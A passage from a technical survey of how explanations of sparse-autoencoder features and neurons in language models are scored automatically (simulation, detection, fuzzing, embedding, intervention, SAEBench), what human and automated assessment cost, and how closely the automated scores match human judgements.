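JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and E is the average over texts. The numerator compares the model's predictions under simulated activations with its normal predictions. The denominator compares its predictions when the neuron is fixed at its average activation with the same normal predictions. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than using the average activation scores 0. Ablation scoring takes much more compute than correlation scoring, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute, so they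 mostly used correlation.

Most of their explanations scored badly. In OpenAI's summary of the same title, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Low scores are expected if most neurons are polysemantic, since no short description would fit them. The approach works better on SAE features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3 Opus as explainer and simulator on 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features scored significantly higher on average.

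EleutherAI, the research group behind the newer pipeline, pointed out in a blog post that simulation is biased toward recall. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", while its explanation is just "the word 'stop'". The simulator will predict that the feature fires on every "stop". If the test consists of the passages where the feature fires most strongly and a few random ones, hardly any will contain "stop" in other contexts, so the explanation will get a high score despite being too broad.

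Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the simulator must produce a number for every token. A shortcut gets all the numbers for a passage at once, but it needs the probabilities the simulator assigns to the tokens of its prompt. Companies that sell access to the leading closed models don't provide these probabilities.

### A rubric applied by a language model

Templeton and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well an explanation matched a passage with the activating text highlighted.

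| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The explanation has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It relates to the passage but not to the text near the highlight, or only vaguely |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the text around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Templeton and colleagues graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features and plotted how often each grade occurred at each activation strength, without using a single scoring formula. The strongest activations all fitted their explanations very well, and the grades fell as the activations got weaker. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The four features were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so their grades aren't typical of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues also graded random features and found them more specific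 than random neurons.

A rubric is closer to a human rating than the other methods are, and it can give partial credit. But the passages in this test all activate the feature. If a feature fires only on ferries, the explanation "means of transport" could still get good grades, because the test would not show that the feature doesn't fire on trains.

The rubric measures an explanation's recall but not its precision, in the sense used above for yes-or-no decisions. *Beyond Top Activations (2025)* makes the same criticism of most evaluations of neuron explanations, which check only whether the explanation matches the inputs that activate the neuron most. Templeton and colleagues say that the rubric measures specificity and leaves out sensitivity, because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept. If we instead treat the explanation as a predictor of the feature, their specificity is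 recall and their sensitivity is precision.

Testing whether a feature fires when its concept appears requires text about the concept, which is hard to produce in an unbiased way. As a basic check, Scaling Monosemanticity used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge's feature fired strongly on all of them. To extend this check to many features, a language model can write the test passages. In SASC, a method described by Atkinson and Feucht, a model writes text to fit the explanation. The score is how much higher the feature's average activation is on this text than on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. However, the model may cover only part of the concept. In EleutherAI's example, it writes sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop".

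### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues wanted scores that also test an explanation on text where the feature is inactive. They argue that simulation puts too much emphasis on how strongly a feature fires. Knowing when it fires matters more, because a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts.

How much a yes-or-no prediction can capture depends on how variable the activations are. For a rare feature, suppose a predictor knows exactly which tokens activate it and always guesses the mean activation. The share of the variance that it captures is approximately

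(mean activation)² / (mean squared activation)

where both means cover only the activating tokens. The invented postponement feature had activations of 8.7, 5.2, 2.9, 1.1 and 0.3. If these are typical, the share is 59%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77 with the real activations. Most of what simulation measures is therefore whether the simulator picks the right tokens, though the strengths do matter somewhat.

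In detection, the scorer gets the explanation and five passages in random order, with nothing marked. It answers 1 for each passage that it expects to activate the feature and 0 for the others. Over M passages, the score is the accuracy:

(1/M) Σₘ 1(ŷₘ = yₘ)

Here ŷₘ is the answer for passage m and yₘ is the correct one. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, random guessing gives an expected score of 0.5. The scorer writes one digit per passage instead of a number for every token, so the test can include many weak activations.

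Fuzzing uses the same format and formula, but with markers around some tokens in each passage. The scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. The marked tokens are the activating ones in only some of the passages. Fuzzing is a simplified form of simulation because the scorer checks proposed tokens instead of finding them.

### Ten passages worked through

Suppose a feature activates on the word "to" when someone moves an event to a later date. The explainer's description, "the preposition 'to', often in descriptions of journeys", has the right word but the wrong context. The first five passages below activate the feature and the other five don't.

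| Passage | Detection answer | Marked word | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hearing moved to Friday. | no (wrong) | to | yes (right) |
| The studio moved the launch to March. | no (wrong) | to | yes (right) |
| Her exam slipped to next week. | no (wrong) | to | yes (right) |
| The council deferred the vote to June. | no (wrong) | to | yes (right) |
| Fog pushed our flight to Tuesday. | yes (right) | to | yes (right) |
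| We drove to Lisbon in a day. | yes (wrong) | day | no (right) |
| He sailed to Crete alone. | yes (wrong) | to | yes (wrong) |
| Copper conducts heat well. | no (right) | heat | no (right) |
| My aunt keeps bees. | no (right) | bees | no (right) |
| Cheap paint fades quickly. | no (right) | fades | no (right) |

In detection, no word is marked, so the scorer looks for passages about journeys. It rejects four of the activating passages and accepts two passages about trips that don't activate the feature, for a score of 4 out of 10. In fuzzing, it accepts passages where the marked word is "to". Its only mistake is the passage about the voyage to Crete, where the marker happened to fall on a "to" that doesn't activate the feature, so it scores 9 out of 10.

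A stricter scorer might reject "to" in the passage about the hearing because a hearing isn't a journey, which would lower the fuzzing score. But some explanations do score high on fuzzing and low on detection in practice. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that fires mostly on the word "is". Its explanation described verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer accepted "is" when it was marked, but in detection it missed sentences containing "is" and picked others that did not activate the feature.

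The reverse mistake is harder to catch with these ten passages. The explanation "text about postponed events" gets the setting right but does not mention "to". It would score 10 out of 10 on detection, and probably on fuzzing too, because all the wrong markers are in unrelated sentences. Fuzzing could expose the omission only if we marked wrong words, such as "hearing" or "Friday", in activating passages. A fuzzing score therefore depends on where the test's builder put the wrong markers.

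When the non-activating passages are random text, both tests also tend to miss overly broad explanations, as simulation does with "stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder passages from features with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations failed to distinguish such features.

### Surprisal and embedding

Surprisal and embedding scoring also test whether an explanation separates activating passages from the rest, but each computes a number for every passage instead of requiring the scorer to answer questions. The score is the AUROC of those numbers.

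For surprisal, the number is how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage. If x is the passage, z the explanation and z₀ the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences", it is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the passage after reading the explanation or the phrase. For instance, "events moved to a later date" might raise the log probability of the sentence about the league from −38 to −34, a gain of 4, and change that of a sentence about soup from −25 to −26, a loss of 1.

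Surprisal scoring needs a base model, one trained only to continue text, and relies on it to adjust its predictions to the explanation. Explanations that name a very common word, such as "to", probably change those predictions little, since the model already predicts the word in most passages. Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal agreed least with the other scores overall, and they believe the setup could be improved.

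Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method embeds the passages, and then the explanation together with an instruction to retrieve related sentences. Each passage gets the cosine similarity between its list v and the explanation's list q:

cos(q, v) = q · v / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

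The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion of a large scorer. A version with 7 billion did not give significantly better scores. The method takes little enough compute to cover far more passages per feature.

Embedding scoring, however, compares general meaning and can miss individual words. One feature in the study activates on words such as "plus". Its explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation because the simulator could find "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. It scored only 0.43 on embedding because a sentence about installation costs does not resemble a description of conjunctions. Another feature's explanation, about movement and direction, scored 0.74 on embedding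 because most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but only 0.04 on simulation because the simulator picked the wrong words.

Across 800 explanations, the scoring methods formed two loose groups. Fuzzing and simulation, which depend on individual tokens, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Embedding and surprisal, which work on whole passages, had a correlation of 0.79. Agreement between the groups was much weaker, with a correlation of only 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. Detection had a correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. Detection and fuzzing are a good choice for researchers who can afford only two scores, because both are fairly cheap and a gap between them often shows what is wrong with the explanation.

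### Intervention scoring

All of these scores, apart from the ablation test for neurons, are based on when a feature fires. Intervention scoring is for features that are easier to describe by what they make the model write, such as the one about reputation mentioned earlier, whose ordinary explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

Paulo and colleagues collected 40 prompts for each feature and cut each prompt off at the first token that activated the feature. They gave the explainer ten of these prompts, along with the next tokens whose probability rose most when they artificially increased the feature's activation. From these, the explainer wrote a summary such as "numbers". For each of the other 30 prompts, the model generated two continuations of up to eight tokens, one normally and one with the feature's activation increased.

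The scorer then gets each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the method records how probable the scorer finds the explanation as the missing word or phrase. The score is the average gain:

S = E[log p(z | changed text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

If S is 0.7, the explanation is typically about twice as probable after the changed text as after the normal text, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. A score near zero means the explanation doesn't describe any visible effect.

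A strong enough push can make any feature look interpretable. If the model writes "seven seven seven" whatever the prompt, "numbers" explains the output well, but we learn little about what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much the push changes the model's next-token probabilities. They adjust the push for each feature until the divergence is within about 10% of the target.

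SAE features scored higher than random directions, particularly with stronger interventions, and real explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled among the features. In the layer examined most closely, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that seem meaningless from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Intervention scores were low in the early layers, perhaps because a change there passes through many more steps before it reaches the output, and eight tokens are too few to show a slow or subtle effect.

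### The version in SAEBench

Many papers that propose a new kind of SAE report the automated interpretability score from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests. This score is based on a form of detection with a smaller and less balanced set of passages.

The test takes 1,000 features that fire at least sometimes and records their activations on 2 million tokens, in passages of 128 tokens. The explainer gets the strongest passages and some others drawn with a probability proportional to their activation. The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, then gets the explanation and 14 shuffled passages:

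- 10 drawn at random
- 2 with the strongest activations
- 2 drawn with a probability proportional to activation

The scorer picks which of 14 passages it predicts will activate the feature. The feature's score is the accuracy over all 14 passages, and the SAE's score is the average over its features.

Later papers don't always describe this rule correctly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) computes the score for 90 SAEs and calls it the "average precision" of the scorer's predictions, but prints the formula for accuracy. Average precision instead rewards a scorer for ranking activating passages above the others. If a scorer picks nothing, its precision is undefined, but its accuracy is 10 out of 14, or 0.71, provided that none of the random passages activates the feature.

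An SAEBench score of 0.71 can therefore mean that the explanation was useless. If the scorer finds only the two strongest passages and makes no other mistakes, it gets 12 out of 14, or 0.86. The useful part of the scale is thus much narrower than 0 to 1, and scores are not comparable with detection scores from a balanced test. An explanation that lets the scorer find half of the activating passages and wrongly accept 2% of the others would get 0.84 on average in SAEBench, but 0.74 in a test with equal numbers of both. SAEBench also favors strong activations when it selects activating passages, so an explanation that fails on the lower deciles loses little.

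### Tools and models in use

Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as an open-source library called Delphi. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the usual explainer and the scorer for simulation, detection and fuzzing. Surprisal scoring used the base version of the same model, and embedding scoring used a small model called Stella. The comparison of Gemma 3 27B labels mentioned above also used Delphi for scoring.

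Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features, their examples and their explanations. It received the explanations that Paulo and colleagues generated for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also has an interactive page where visitors can compare the SAEBench results of more than 200 SAEs, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Anyone can run SAEBench on a new SAE, but the automated interpretability test requires a key for OpenAI's paid service, according to SAEBench's installation page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

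Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and some researchers have moved to newer scorers, such as GPT-5-mini in *C²R*. Changing the scorer can change the scores even when the explanations stay the same. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the 70B scorer with the 8B version, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Switching from an SAE with 131,000 features to one with 16,000 lowered it half as much, to 0.73. Two papers that used different scorers could therefore report a difference between their SAEs that comes entirely from the scorers.

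## What human and automated assessment cost

Published SAEs have far more than a few hundred features, so the cost of assessing each feature matters a great deal. With only a few hundred, researchers could use the best scorer available, or several people, at little expense.

### How many features there are

The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, more than any single SAE in two large open releases from 2025 and 2026. Those releases have more features in total because they cover every layer of several models.

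*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has two SAEs for every layer of seven models, each with between 32,768 and 131,072 features, for a total of 544 SAEs and about 37 million features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger set for five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with SAEs at three places in every layer, in two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and at two levels of sparsity. The five models have 188 layers in total, which makes 2,256 SAEs and about 314 million features. This count leaves out the versions for chat models, which would double it, and some wider SAEs with up to a million features each.

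Paulo and colleagues expected the largest Llama models to require hundreds of millions or even billions of explanations. Gemma Scope 2 would require that many for models with at most 27 billion parameters. Researchers don't have to assess all of them, because they can work with one SAE at a time. Many features are also probably near-duplicates, since Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs on nearby layers were highly similar. But assessing even one wide SAE takes a lot of reading, and McDougall and colleagues measured interpretability with an automated system instead of human raters.

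### What human ratings would cost

If a person can rate a feature in two minutes, rating one million features would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Having three people rate every feature would take 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years.

The two-minute figure is an assumption, and probably low for a rater who has to work out what the feature means. The closest published times are for other kinds of annotation. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of narratives in text, allowed annotators 4 minutes per document for one task and 10 for another. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level search questions, annotating a question took 10 minutes on average and validating one took 4. Writing a feature explanation is more like annotating a question, and checking a finished explanation is more like validating one. At 4 minutes per feature,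 a million features would take one rater 67,000 hours, or 33 person-years.

Wages vary about as much as the times. *MRMR* paid a base rate of $7 an hour. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) hired people through a staffing agency at $15 an hour and raised the rate to $18 for a group that worked quickly and agreed well. *From Variance to Invariance* paid €18.30 an hour. The table shows what one rater per feature would cost for a million features.

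| Time per feature | Hours | At $7 an hour | At $15 an hour | At $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33,000 | $230,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 minutes | 67,000 | $470,000 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Real annotation projects are much smaller. *Annotator in the Loop* employed eight people for 17 hours a week over ten weeks, a total of 1,360 hours. At two minutes per feature, they could have rated about 41,000 features once, less than a third of an SAE with 131,072 features.

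These figures also make human assessment look cheaper than it would be on the tests given to language models, because a two-minute rating takes much less work. If a person judged 100 passages per feature at 10 seconds each, one feature would take about 17 minutes and cost $4.17 at $15 an hour. Checks on a small sample are still affordable. The three annotators in *C²R* made 450 predictions each, which would take less than four hours in total at 10 seconds per prediction.

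### What automated scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices. Their estimates cover token-by-token simulation and the shortcut that handles a whole passage at once.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
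| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring takes only about 4,000 input tokens per feature. At $0.13 per million tokens, that comes to roughly $50 for the 100,000 features.

Detection uses 17,000 tokens, but the 100 passages, at 32 tokens each, account for only 3,200 of them. The scorer sees five passages at a time, so detection takes 20 prompts, and the instructions and worked examples repeated in each prompt add up to 11,900 tokens. Each answer is a list of five digits, for which 12 tokens are enough.

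All-at-once simulation needs about 1,050 input tokens per passage and the other form needs nearly 5,000, compared with 170 for detection. Most of the simulation input is repeated text too. Some providers charge less for text they have just processed, a discount that Paulo and colleagues did not include. If the repeated text were free, all-at-once simulation would be billed for about three times as many tokens as detection instead of six.

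Embedding avoids the repetition. The model processes each passage once and the explanation once, and generates no text. It is also much smaller, so each token costs less. The list of numbers for a passage doesn't depend on the explanation, so a researcher could embed one set of random passages and reuse the lists for every feature.

The choice of scorer affects cost about as much as the choice of method. The Llama figures imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for both input and output. The Claude figures fit prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude therefore costs about nine times as much as Llama for detection and almost twelve times as much for token-by-token simulation, where output makes up 9% of the tokens and 32% of Claude's bill.

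Paulo and colleagues argue that the fairest comparison is between cheap methods with Llama and simulation with Claude. Llama and Claude gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores, so paying more for Claude added little for those methods, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average. On that comparison, even all-at-once simulation costs about 47 times as much as fuzzing.

### Updating the prices

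Token prices change, but anyone can put new ones into the token counts. Detection on 100,000 features uses 1,700 million input tokens and 24 million output tokens, so its cost in dollars is

1,700 × (input price) + 24 × (output price)

with both prices per million tokens. For example, a small scorer at $0.25 for input and $2 for output would cost $425 + $48 = $473. That is only a little less than Llama cost in 2024.

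The formula is for a scorer that answers immediately. Many newer models write out reasoning first, and providers usually bill it as output. With 200 tokens of reasoning per prompt, the output would rise from 240 to 4,240 tokens per feature and the total cost from $473 to $1,273. A newer scorer can therefore cost more than an older one even if its tokens are cheaper.

### The cost of writing the explanations

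The scoring costs above don't include writing the explanations. Paulo and colleagues give the cost of that as $200 per million features, which is hard to reconcile with their method. They gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, or 1,280 tokens. At the Llama price implied by their scoring table, the passages alone would cost about $435 per million features. The instructions and the lists of activations would add to that.

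The $200 figure makes more sense with a cheaper explainer or a shorter prompt. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI estimated $160 per million explanations with GPT-4o mini and 963-token prompts. The $200 may have come from a similar calculation. The discrepancy hardly affects the total, since scoring a million features by detection with Llama would cost $5,880.

In the same post, EleutherAI wrote that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These totals are easier to misread, but the post's estimates per million features show what they cover.

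| Step | Input tokens per feature | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an explanation | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five passages | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation, five passages | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Explaining and scoring each feature once with Claude costs $5,940 per million features, or about $8,900 for 1.5 million. This is close to the announced $8,500, which therefore seems to cover a score based on only five passages. EleutherAI's fuzzing experiments used 70. With 100 passages, the Claude score alone would cost about $51,000 per million features, close to the later estimate by Paulo and colleagues.

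A score based on five passages is very rough. If the scorer is right 75% of the time in the long run, the standard error is about 19 percentage points with five passages and 4 with 100.

### What raises or lowers the bill

The cost of a given method is roughly proportional to the number of passages per feature, the price of the scorer and the number of features. The number of features is often the easiest to reduce. SAEBench scores 1,000 features per SAE, and detection on that many would cost about $6 with Llama at the 2024 price. People could rate 1,000 features in 33 hours, which would cost $500 at $15 an hour. Scoring every feature is worthwhile mainly when someone wants to look up individual features later.

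The cost of human assessment also grows with the number of raters per item. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would cost about $600 for three raters to check one explanation of a vision neuron against every image in a dataset. Automated methods also cost more when the model does more than answer a fixed set of questions. For example, an agent that investigates features costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

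Researchers with their own hardware spend time rather than money. On one graphics card, EleutherAI's compressed version of Llama 3 70B took 4.3 seconds to judge five passages. At that speed, judging 100 passages for one feature would take 86 seconds, and doing so for a million features would take nearly 24,000 hours if the prompts ran one after another. People rating a million features at two minutes each would need only about 40% longer, although they would be doing a much smaller task. But a laboratory can spread the model's work over many cards more easily than it can hire many raters.

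### What the estimates leave out

Before scoring features, researchers have to run the language model over a lot of text and store the activations. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, though much of that was presumably for training the SAEs. Scoring needs far less storage because most activations are zero. Qwen-Scope's SAEs keep 50 or 100 activations per token. On a sample of 10 million tokens, at 12 bytes per activation, all 544 SAEs would produce about 5 terabytes.

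Rare features require more text to assess. Collecting 100 activating passages for a feature that fires on one token in a million takes about 100 million tokens, ten times as many as Paulo and colleagues used. Researchers must either process the extra text or leave such features out.

Writing prompts also takes skilled work. Paulo and colleagues think Claude's explanations might have been better with prompts optimized for that model. Two weeks of such work would cost $1,200 even at an annotator's rate of $15 an hour, twice the cost of running detection on 100,000 features with Llama. Prompt design is a fixed cost, so it matters less in a very large run.

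Human studies have similar overheads. Someone must write the instructions, run a pilot, train the raters and exclude careless answers. *Annotator in the Loop* also paid bonuses after the project ended. The wages above don't include agency fees or the researchers' time supervising the work. Raters with specialist knowledge would probably cost more than annotators like those in *C²R*, who had high-school-level English.

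### Cost per feature

The automated costs in the table assume 100 passages per feature and 2024 prices, and the human costs assume $15 an hour. The last column shows what each method would cost for all 37 million features of Qwen-Scope. Automation is not always cheaper, since token-by-token simulation with Claude costs more than four times as much as a two-minute human rating.

| Method | Cost per feature | All of Qwen-Scope |
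|---|---|---|
| Writing an explanation, Llama | at least $0.0004 | at least $16,000 |
| Embedding | $0.0005 | $19,000 |
| Detection, Llama | $0.006 | $220,000 |
| Fuzzing, Llama | $0.007 | $250,000 |
| Simulation all at once, Llama | $0.036 | $1.3 million |
| Detection, Claude | $0.055 | $2.0 million |
| Fuzzing, Claude | $0.062 | $2.3 million |
| Simulation token by token, Llama | $0.19 | $7.0 million |
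| Simulation all at once, Claude | $0.32 | $12 million |
| One person, 2 minutes | $0.50 | $19 million |
| Simulation token by token, Claude | $2.19 | $82 million |
| Three people, 4 minutes each | $3.00 | $110 million |
| One person, 100 passages at 10 seconds each | $4.17 | $160 million |

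## How closely automated scores match human judgement

Automated scoring saves money, but it is useful only if its scores roughly match human judgements of the same features. Researchers usually check this by having people and an automated method assess the same few dozen features and correlating the two sets of scores. Because the samples are small, most of the published correlations are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

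### Human ratings of 81 explanations

Paulo and colleagues asked people to judge how well an explanation fitted a passage. The raters chose one of four options:

1. The explanation has nothing to do with the text.
2. It relates vaguely to the text.
3. It is incomplete, but what it describes is in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

The study covered 81 explanations and 700 passages, so explanations got eight or nine ratings on average, and each got at least five. A feature's human score was its average rating. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each automated score with the human scores.

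| Automated score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.69 means that fuzzing scores and human ratings rank the explanations of two randomly chosen features in the same order about 75% of the time. The figure for embedding is about 61%, and for unrelated scores it would be 50%. Fuzzing is therefore useful for sorting a large set of explanations, but it is a poor basis for judging any single one.

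Paulo and colleagues suggest embedding scoring as a quick way to separate bad explanations from good ones, but with a correlation of 0.32, the method would let many bad explanations through.

The comparison probably favors fuzzing somewhat. The top rating refers to token activations, so the raters, like the fuzzing scorer, were checking explanations against particular tokens, whereas detection, surprisal and embedding work on whole passages.

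### A second test of fuzzing

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, ran a similar study with four expert raters. The study used 20 features from each of five layers, apparently for each of two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The raters saw each explanation next to the feature's strongest activations and scored from 1 to 4 how faithful it was to them and how fully it covered them. The Spearman correlation between fuzzing scores and the averaged ratings was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Llama.

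The raters did not agree especially well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.64 for the Gemma features and 0.57 for the Llama features. Mercorio and colleagues call this substantial, though a common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.67. But averaging the four raters' judgements removes much of the noise. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, a score that perfectly captured what the four had in common would still correlate above 0.9 with their average. Most of the gap between a correlation of 0.6 and 1 must therefore come from the fuzzing scores, or from a difference between what fuzzing tests and what the raters were asked.

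Mercorio and colleagues also tested a score of their own that doesn't need a language model to read passages. For each feature, it compares two lists: the features with the most similar explanations and the features that most often fire at the same time. If the postponement feature tends to fire together with features described as "delays" and "rescheduled flights", its explanation gets a high score. The score's correlation with human judgement was 0.50 to 0.63 for Gemma and 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama, depending on the embedding model, about the same as for fuzzing.

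This correlation is surprisingly high for such an indirect measure, but the sampling helped raise it. The researchers chose features that covered the full range of their score, which tends to increase a correlation. The score can also penalize correct explanations because, as Mercorio and colleagues point out, a verb and its object may fire together even though they mean different things.

### Testing a feature without an explanation

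In both studies, a low score could mean that the explanation was bad or that the feature was unclear. Paulo and Belrose removed this ambiguity by dropping the explanation. They argue that writing one requires choosing a prompt and settings, which probably affect the score but have nothing to do with the feature. They also doubt that every clear feature can be described in a short phrase.

Their main method, intruder detection, adapts word intrusion. In each question, the assessor sees five 32-token passages, four that activate the feature being scored and an intruder that activates some other feature but not this one, and has to name the intruder. A program draws the four activating passages from a single activation decile, picked at random for each question. Markers show which tokens activate the feature in those four passages. The intruder has markers around randomly chosen tokens, about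 as many as the others have on average, so that a lack of markers doesn't give it away. A feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles, and random guessing would score about 20%.

For the postponement feature, the four passages might have markers on "postponed", "deferred", "pushed" and "until". An intruder about copper, with a marker on "heat", would be easy to spot. If the feature also fired on Korean text, a question might contain two passages about postponement and two in Korean, and the copper passage would no longer stand out.

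Because the four passages come from the same decile, a feature could score well even if its strong and weak activations mean different things. Paulo and Belrose tested for this with a variant in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. It picked out a passage from the highest decile among four from the lowest only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because strong examples share an obvious theme that a weak one doesn't fit, while weak examples have no clear theme. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features are not simple on-off detectors of a single concept.

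### People and language models on the intruder task

Paulo and Belrose tested themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Their overall accuracy was 65%, but they scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of several models they tried, answered 50 or 100 questions per feature (the paper gives both numbers). Its accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with theirs.

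| Language model | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The smallest model found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely more often than by guessing, but its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human ones. Even a high correlation therefore doesn't make a model's 60% equivalent to a person's 60%. When Paulo and Belrose sorted the features into five grades, people mostly gave a feature a higher grade than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. That seems right as a general tendency, but practice with each feature may also have helped the people, whereas Claude started afresh each time.

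The four larger models had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with each other, higher than any of them had with people. This could mean that the models make the same mistakes, but the small number of human answers also tends to lower the correlations with people. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, a person answering 15 questions per feature and a model answering 100 would have an expected correlation of about 0.91, even with identical true accuracy on every feature. More than half of the gap between 0.84 and 1 could then be due to chance.

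Two people also answered three to five questions about each of the same 40 features. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The 0.87 is suspiciously high for so few questions. If two people understood the features equally well but answered different questions, with four questions per feature and the same spread of 25 points, their scores would have a correlation of only about 0.60 on average. Most likely the two people answered the same questions, so an easy question raised both scores. The 0.87 would then partly reflect which questions were hard, not only how clear the features were.

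Using the researchers as raters is less of a problem here than it would be in a rating study, because each question has a right answer that enthusiasm for the method can't change. But it does make the 65% a less reliable guide to how other people would score. Paulo and Belrose designed the task and have read many SAE features, so newcomers would probably do worse, and their scores might track the model's less closely.

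On the same 56 features, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Paulo and Belrose scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, instead of plain accuracy. The results show that explanation-based scores are a less accurate guide than intruder detection to whether people can recognize a feature. However, comparing 0.84 for intruder detection with 0.69 for fuzzing is not a fair test of which instrument is better. The model and the people did the same task in intruder detection but different tasks in fuzzing, and fuzzing also depends on the quality of an explanation that the people never saw.

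### Example embedding

Intruder detection needs a capable language model, as the result for Llama 3.1 8B shows. Paulo and Belrose therefore also tried example embedding, which takes much less compute and uses an embedding model of only 22 million parameters. The method tests whether a feature's activating passages resemble each other more than they resemble other text.

The method embeds N activating passages e₊ and N non-activating passages e₋. It then takes one more passage of each kind, q₊ and q₋, and computes how much closer each is to its own group, using cosine similarity:

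Δ₊ = (1/N) [ Σ cos(q₊, e₊) − Σ cos(q₊, e₋) ]

Δ₋ = (1/N) [ Σ cos(q₋, e₋) − Σ cos(q₋, e₊) ]

If a new passage about a postponed match has an average similarity of 0.35 to the other activating passages and 0.10 to the rest, Δ₊ is 0.25. The method repeats this with many draws and computes an AUROC from the values, which is near 0.5 when the activating passages share nothing that the embedding model can detect.

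The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder accuracy. Paulo and Belrose think the method scores features too low because, like embedding scoring, it can miss individual words, and an off-the-shelf embedding model is unlikely to interpret the markers around them correctly. But the method is fast, and its correlation with human accuracy was almost the same as that of detection, which needs a written explanation and a large scorer.

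### The earlier parallel in vision

Researchers who study vision networks had already replaced human raters in a similar way. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues published human responses that record each person's choice, confidence and reaction time. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then built an automated measure of how interpretable people would find a unit (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024).

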